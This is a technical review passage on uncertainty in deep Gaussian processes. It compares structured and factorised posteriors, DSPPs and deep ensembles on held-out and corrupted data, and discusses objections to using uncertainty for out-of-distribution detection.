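Lindinger and colleagues designed an experiment in which the test inputs lie away from the training data but their correct outputs are known. They projected every input onto a random direction, sorted the data by the result, then trained on one half and tested on the other. They repeated this ten times on each of eight UCI datasets, which have 506 to 45,730 rows and 4 to 16 inputs. For comparison, they trained on a random 90% of each dataset and tested on the remaining 10%.

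The models were a single sparse GP, a factorised deep GP, a deep GP with the stripes-and-arrow posterior, and a deep GP trained by stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. All had 128 inducing points, and the deep models had PCA mean functions and five GPs in each hidden layer. The table shows the average log-likelihood on the held-out halves, with standard errors in brackets. The deep GPs in the table have three layers, and "structured" means the stripes-and-arrow posterior.

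| Dataset | Single sparse GP | Factorised deep GP | Structured deep GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | −3.49 (0.23) | −3.41 (0.19) | −3.38 (0.18) |
| Energy | −2.90 (0.63) | −3.45 (0.86) | −2.95 (0.74) |
| Concrete | −3.91 (0.11) | −3.71 (0.09) | −3.68 (0.08) |
| Red wine | −1.01 (0.02) | −1.01 (0.02) | −1.01 (0.02) |
| kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.66 (0.04) | 0.98 (0.04) | 0.94 (0.03) |
| Power plant | −3.44 (0.29) | −3.82 (0.31) | −3.82 (0.27) |
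| Naval | 3.20 (0.32) | 2.26 (0.37) | 2.95 (0.27) |
| Protein | −3.20 (0.04) | −3.23 (0.06) | −3.19 (0.05) |

The factorised deep GP beat the single GP on three datasets, tied on one and lost on four. Only its win on the robot arm data is far outside the standard errors. On the protein data, it led the single GP by 0.12 on the random splits but did not lead on the held-out halves.

The sampled deep GP's results changed even more. On random splits of the concrete data, its three-layer version scored −2.88, better than the single GP's −3.09. On the held-out halves, it scored −4.71, worse than the single GP's −3.91. The sampler's convergence problems may explain the drop. A good likelihood on ordinary test points was a poor predictor of the likelihood farther from the training data.

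The standard errors are large because some directions give much harder splits than others. So Lindinger and colleagues computed, within each split, the share of test points at which one model gave the higher likelihood. The structured deep GP's share was 73% on the energy data, 67% on naval, 57% on concrete and wine, and 55% on Boston, but only 36% on the robot arm data, 44% on power and 49% on protein.

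They count a difference as significant if the share is more than one standard error from 50%, which gives the structured posterior five wins and one loss. This standard is loose, because chance alone would produce one or two such wins in eight datasets. At two standard errors, only the wins on energy, wine and naval and the loss on the robot arm data remain.

The training method mattered about as much as the choice of posterior. Lindinger and colleagues also trained factorised deep GPs with natural gradients, and these did worse on the held-out halves than those trained with Adam, a standard optimiser. On the energy data, the Adam version did better at 77% of the points, a larger margin than the structured posterior had over the factorised one.

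### How the variance changed with distance

Lindinger and colleagues plotted the predictive variance, including observation noise, against distance from the training data, but only for the robot arm data. The variance rose with distance for the single GP and both deep GPs. At any given distance, it was highest for the single GP, lower for the structured deep GP, and lowest for the factorised deep GP.

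Another test was to plot the squared error against the predicted variance, which should be equal on average if the error bars are the right size. The single GP came close to this, but both its variances and its errors were large. The factorised deep GP was overconfident away from the data, where its squared errors were larger than its variances. The structured deep GP was more accurate than the single GP and less overconfident than the factorised one.

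This is the most direct evidence that a trained deep GP's variance can still rise with distance from the training data, and that the usual approximation makes that variance too small. The evidence comes from one dataset and is presented as smoothed curves. The PCA mean functions probably helped, and a zero-mean model might not have done as well.

The robot arm dataset is also the one where the factorised model won at 64% of the test points, which is compatible with the finding that it was overconfident. Suppose two models both have the correct mean, but one has the correct variance and the other's is 30% too small. The overconfident model gives the higher likelihood wherever the error is below 0.91 true standard deviations, which is 64% of the time. Its average log-likelihood is still lower by 0.04, because its losses at the remaining points outweigh these gains.

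Counting wins therefore favours slightly overconfident models. If the structured posterior also gave wider error bars on the other datasets, its five wins there are somewhat more impressive than they look from the percentages.

The held-out inputs were not very far from the training data. Suppose a dataset has eight independent standard Gaussian inputs. The robot arm data also has eight inputs, though not with exactly this distribution. After a split along one direction, two training inputs are typically 3.8 units apart, and a training input and a test input are typically 4.2 apart. The difference is about 8% on average because the split affects only one of the eight dimensions. So the test covers the edge of the data, but not inputs many lengthscales away.

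### Deep sigma point processes and deep ensembles

Lindinger and colleagues did not test a deep ensemble, but Van der Lende and colleagues compared one with a deep GP and a deep sigma point process (DSPP), a deep GP variant that Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner introduced in 2020.

An ordinary deep GP draws random hidden values for each input. A DSPP instead uses a small number $Q$ of learned positions, called sigma points. If the first layer gives an input a hidden mean $\mu_1$ and variance $v_1$, the hidden values are

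$$h^{(j)} = \mu_1 + \xi^{(j)}\sqrt{v_1}, \qquad j = 1,\dots,Q$$

and training chooses the numbers $\xi^{(j)}$ and a weight $\omega^{(j)}$ for each. Passing every $h^{(j)}$ through the next layer gives $Q$ Gaussian predictions, and the model's prediction is their weighted mixture. Van der Lende and colleagues used eight sigma points.

A deep GP is also trained differently from a DSPP. It maximises the average log probability of the observation over its hidden draws, whereas a DSPP maximises the log probability of the observation under the whole mixture. Both subtract the same KL penalty. DSPP training therefore optimises the distribution used for prediction, which should make the error bars fit ordinary test data better. A possible drawback is that variance in the layers can then help to explain noisy targets, so it may no longer measure only a lack of data.

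The first dataset, CASP, has 45,730 protein structures with nine features. The models predict a number between 0 and 21 ångströms. The second, ESR, has 11,500 one-second recordings of brain activity with 178 features, and the models predict whether each recording shows a seizure. Van der Lende and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. Lower is better in every column except accuracy:

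| Dataset | Model | Negative log-likelihood | ECE | Average absolute error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | Deep GP | 3.412 | 0.132 | 3.425 | |
| Protein | DSPP | 2.985 | 0.026 | 4.016 | |
| Protein | Deep ensemble | 3.387 | 0.112 | 5.525 | |
| Seizure | Deep GP | 0.258 | 0.054 | | 91.2% |
| Seizure | DSPP | 0.091 | 0.035 | | 96.9% |
| Seizure | Deep ensemble | 0.073 | 0.040 | | 97.6% |

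The DSPP had the lowest ECE on both datasets. On the protein data, the deep GP had the smallest prediction errors but was overconfident at nearly every confidence level. Its ECE was 0.132, which is what Gaussian error bars about 65% as wide as they should be would produce.

The deep GP on the protein data had one hidden layer of three GPs. Van der Lende and colleagues included models with no hidden layers in their search over DSPP architectures, and their table of chosen settings lists no hidden layer for the protein data. The DSPP, the best calibrated deep model on that dataset, was therefore probably a single sparse GP trained with a different objective. On the seizure data, the deep GP had one hidden layer of five GPs and the DSPP had two.

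On the same protein dataset, Lindinger and colleagues reported a negative log-likelihood of 2.91 for an ordinary single sparse GP on random splits, which is better than all three models here. The splits differ slightly, but the length of training is probably a bigger difference. Lindinger and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, about 250 passes through the data, while van der Lende and colleagues trained for 20 passes. The protein results of van der Lende and colleagues may therefore reflect incomplete training as much as the merits of the models.

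### Five kinds of corruption

Van der Lende and colleagues then corrupted the test inputs in five ways, with a severity $s$ between 0 and 0.8. They had standardised each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The last column below is a calculation of how far a corrupted input typically lies from the centre of the data at $s=0.8$, relative to a clean input. It assumes that the noise has a scale of 1 at full severity.

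| Corruption | What happens to the features | Relative distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Each gains noise with a standard deviation proportional to $s$ | 1.28 |
| Masking | Each becomes 0 with probability $s$ | 0.45 |
| Scaling | All grow by a factor of $1+s$ | 1.80 |
| Permutation | Each takes the value from another row with probability $s$ | 1.00 |
| Outliers | Each moves by three standard deviations with probability $s$ | 2.86 |

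Masking sets features to 0, the average value of a standardised feature, so it moves inputs toward the centre. Masked inputs are closer on average to the training inputs than the training inputs are to each other, so a distance-aware model should not become less certain about them. But masking also removes information, so the errors grow. A single GP that behaved correctly would therefore look overconfident on masked inputs. Permutation leaves the distance from the centre unchanged, but it can create combinations of features that never occur in training.

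At each severity, one published box plot combines 25 values, from five training runs and five corruptions, so readers cannot separate the effects of moving away from the data and losing information. The plots also show ECE and error but not variance, so readers cannot tell whether any model's variance rose.

On the protein data, the ensemble's ECE stayed near 0.11 at every severity. The deep GP had the highest ECE and the largest increase, while the DSPP's ECE rose gradually but remained the lowest at most severities. The ensemble's errors were also stable, but they were larger than those of both GP models at every severity. This stability is weak evidence of good uncertainty estimates, because an ensemble that has learned little from its inputs would be equally stable when they change.

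On the seizure data, the ensemble was the most accurate model at every severity, and the DSPP's accuracy fell more sharply. All three models kept a low ECE. The DSPP usually had the lowest median ECE, but its results varied more at high severities.

The paper's abstract describes deep ensembles as more robust in both performance and calibration, whereas its conclusion emphasises the DSPP's calibration under moderate shifts. Both views have some support, depending on whether robustness means that a score changes little or that it stays good. The protein results favour the DSPP on the level of calibration, and the seizure results favour the ensemble on accuracy. Two datasets are too few to settle which method is better in general.

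### A depth test in one dimension

Zhao and colleagues designed a one-dimensional test to show how a model's depth and the number of random draws in training affect its uncertainty. They drew a function from a single GP with kernel $\exp(-(x-x')^2)$, trained the models on inputs between −3 and 3, and tested them between −5 and 5. The kernel's lengthscale is 0.71 in the usual convention, so the test extends 2.8 lengthscales beyond each end of the data.

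Zhao and colleagues compared a deep GP with two hidden layers of width 10 to deep kernel learning, which puts a single GP layer on top of a feed-forward network. Both models became less overconfident as the number of draws grew, and their predictions were reasonable with 20 or more. With few draws, the deep GP's predictions looked better, but the gap narrowed with more draws. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the deeper GP layers.

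The experiment does not support a conclusion about depth because it compared the deep GP with a different type of model, not with a shallower GP. The natural baseline would be a single GP with the kernel that generated the data. No model can get a better log-likelihood than that GP on average, so extra layers could not have improved the average score. Such data could still show whether extra layers make predictions worse, but only if the deep GP is compared with the single GP. Zhao and colleagues plot their results but give no scores for the region outside the training range.

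Two models with the same layers can differ in their uncertainty if one is trained with one draw and the other with 20. On CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues reduced the ECE of a deep kernel model from 6.5% to 4.3% by increasing the draws from 1 to 20. Comparisons between deep models are therefore hard to interpret unless the models use the same number of draws.

### Comparisons that isolate depth or width

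Few experiments change the number of layers and leave everything else alone:

| Study | What varies | What stays the same | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindinger and colleagues | Two or three layers | Five GPs per hidden layer, 128 inducing points, training settings | Random splits and held-out halves |
| van der Lende and colleagues | One, two, four or eight hidden layers | Width 1, 128 inducing points, 20 passes through the data | Ordinary test data only |
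| Popescu and colleagues | One, two or three hidden layers | Kernel and number of inducing points | Other image datasets |

Adding a third layer to the two-layer factorised deep GP changed its likelihood on the held-out halves by no more than about one standard error on any dataset. For the structured deep GP, the only clear change was an improvement on the naval data, from 2.20 to 2.95. One extra layer is a small change, so these results do not rule out the losses that theory predicts for much deeper models.

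In van der Lende and colleagues' experiment, the DSPP's likelihood tended to get worse with depth on the protein data, but deeper models did better on the seizure data. Their main comparison does not isolate depth because they tuned the number of layers, the learning rate and the number of inducing points together. They scored each candidate on validation data from the same source as the training data.

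None of these experiments isolates the effect of width. Pleiss and Cunningham's width experiments do, but they used ordinary test points, so no test here shows how a deep GP's variance far from its data changes as its hidden layers widen.

### Objections to outlier detection

A more basic objection is that outlier detection does not measure what researchers want from uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which of the known classes an input belongs to, not whether the input comes from the training distribution. A model trained to separate cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both. If the dog has features that point toward "truck", the model may classify it with confidence.

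Their experiments show this failure in both directions. They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and used distances between its features to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.54, close to chance, because the network gave dogs and cats similar features. Familiar images can also be uncertain for good reasons. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUC of only about 0.6.

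Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty does not solve the problem. As training data accumulate, the posterior over a network's weights narrows and epistemic uncertainty shrinks, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. When they applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a three-class classifier, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew, until it approached that of a network with fixed weights.

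This argument applies to models with a fixed number of uncertain parameters, but not to a single GP with a squared exponential kernel, whose variance at a far input stays close to its prior value no matter how many observations it has elsewhere. The comparison between DUE and SNGP illustrated this difference.

The objection about features is harder to answer, because it describes feature collapse, which a GP on top of the network cannot undo.

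Raina and Schmah's results, though not a reply to Li and colleagues, suggest that the loss of epistemic uncertainty matters less when data are scarce. As their MNIST training set grew from 500 to 5,000 images, the average AUC of mutual information rose from 0.87 to 0.95, apparently because the benefit of better features outweighed any narrowing of the posterior. These training sets are much smaller than the ones that most concern Li and colleagues.

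Another answer is to use a different test. Gillis and Trappenberg distinguish outlier detection from selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when its prediction is unreliable. For selective prediction, uncertainty about the correct output is the right quantity, and the test can use inputs whose correct outputs are known. In the medical test of van Amersfoort and colleagues, for example, the most uncertain cases went to an expert.

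Li and colleagues give a practical reason to treat the two goals separately. They trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another to be uncertain about a separate set of outlier images. The second network was better at detecting images from most of the unfamiliar datasets, but its accuracy was more than 10% lower on altered images whose correct labels had not changed.
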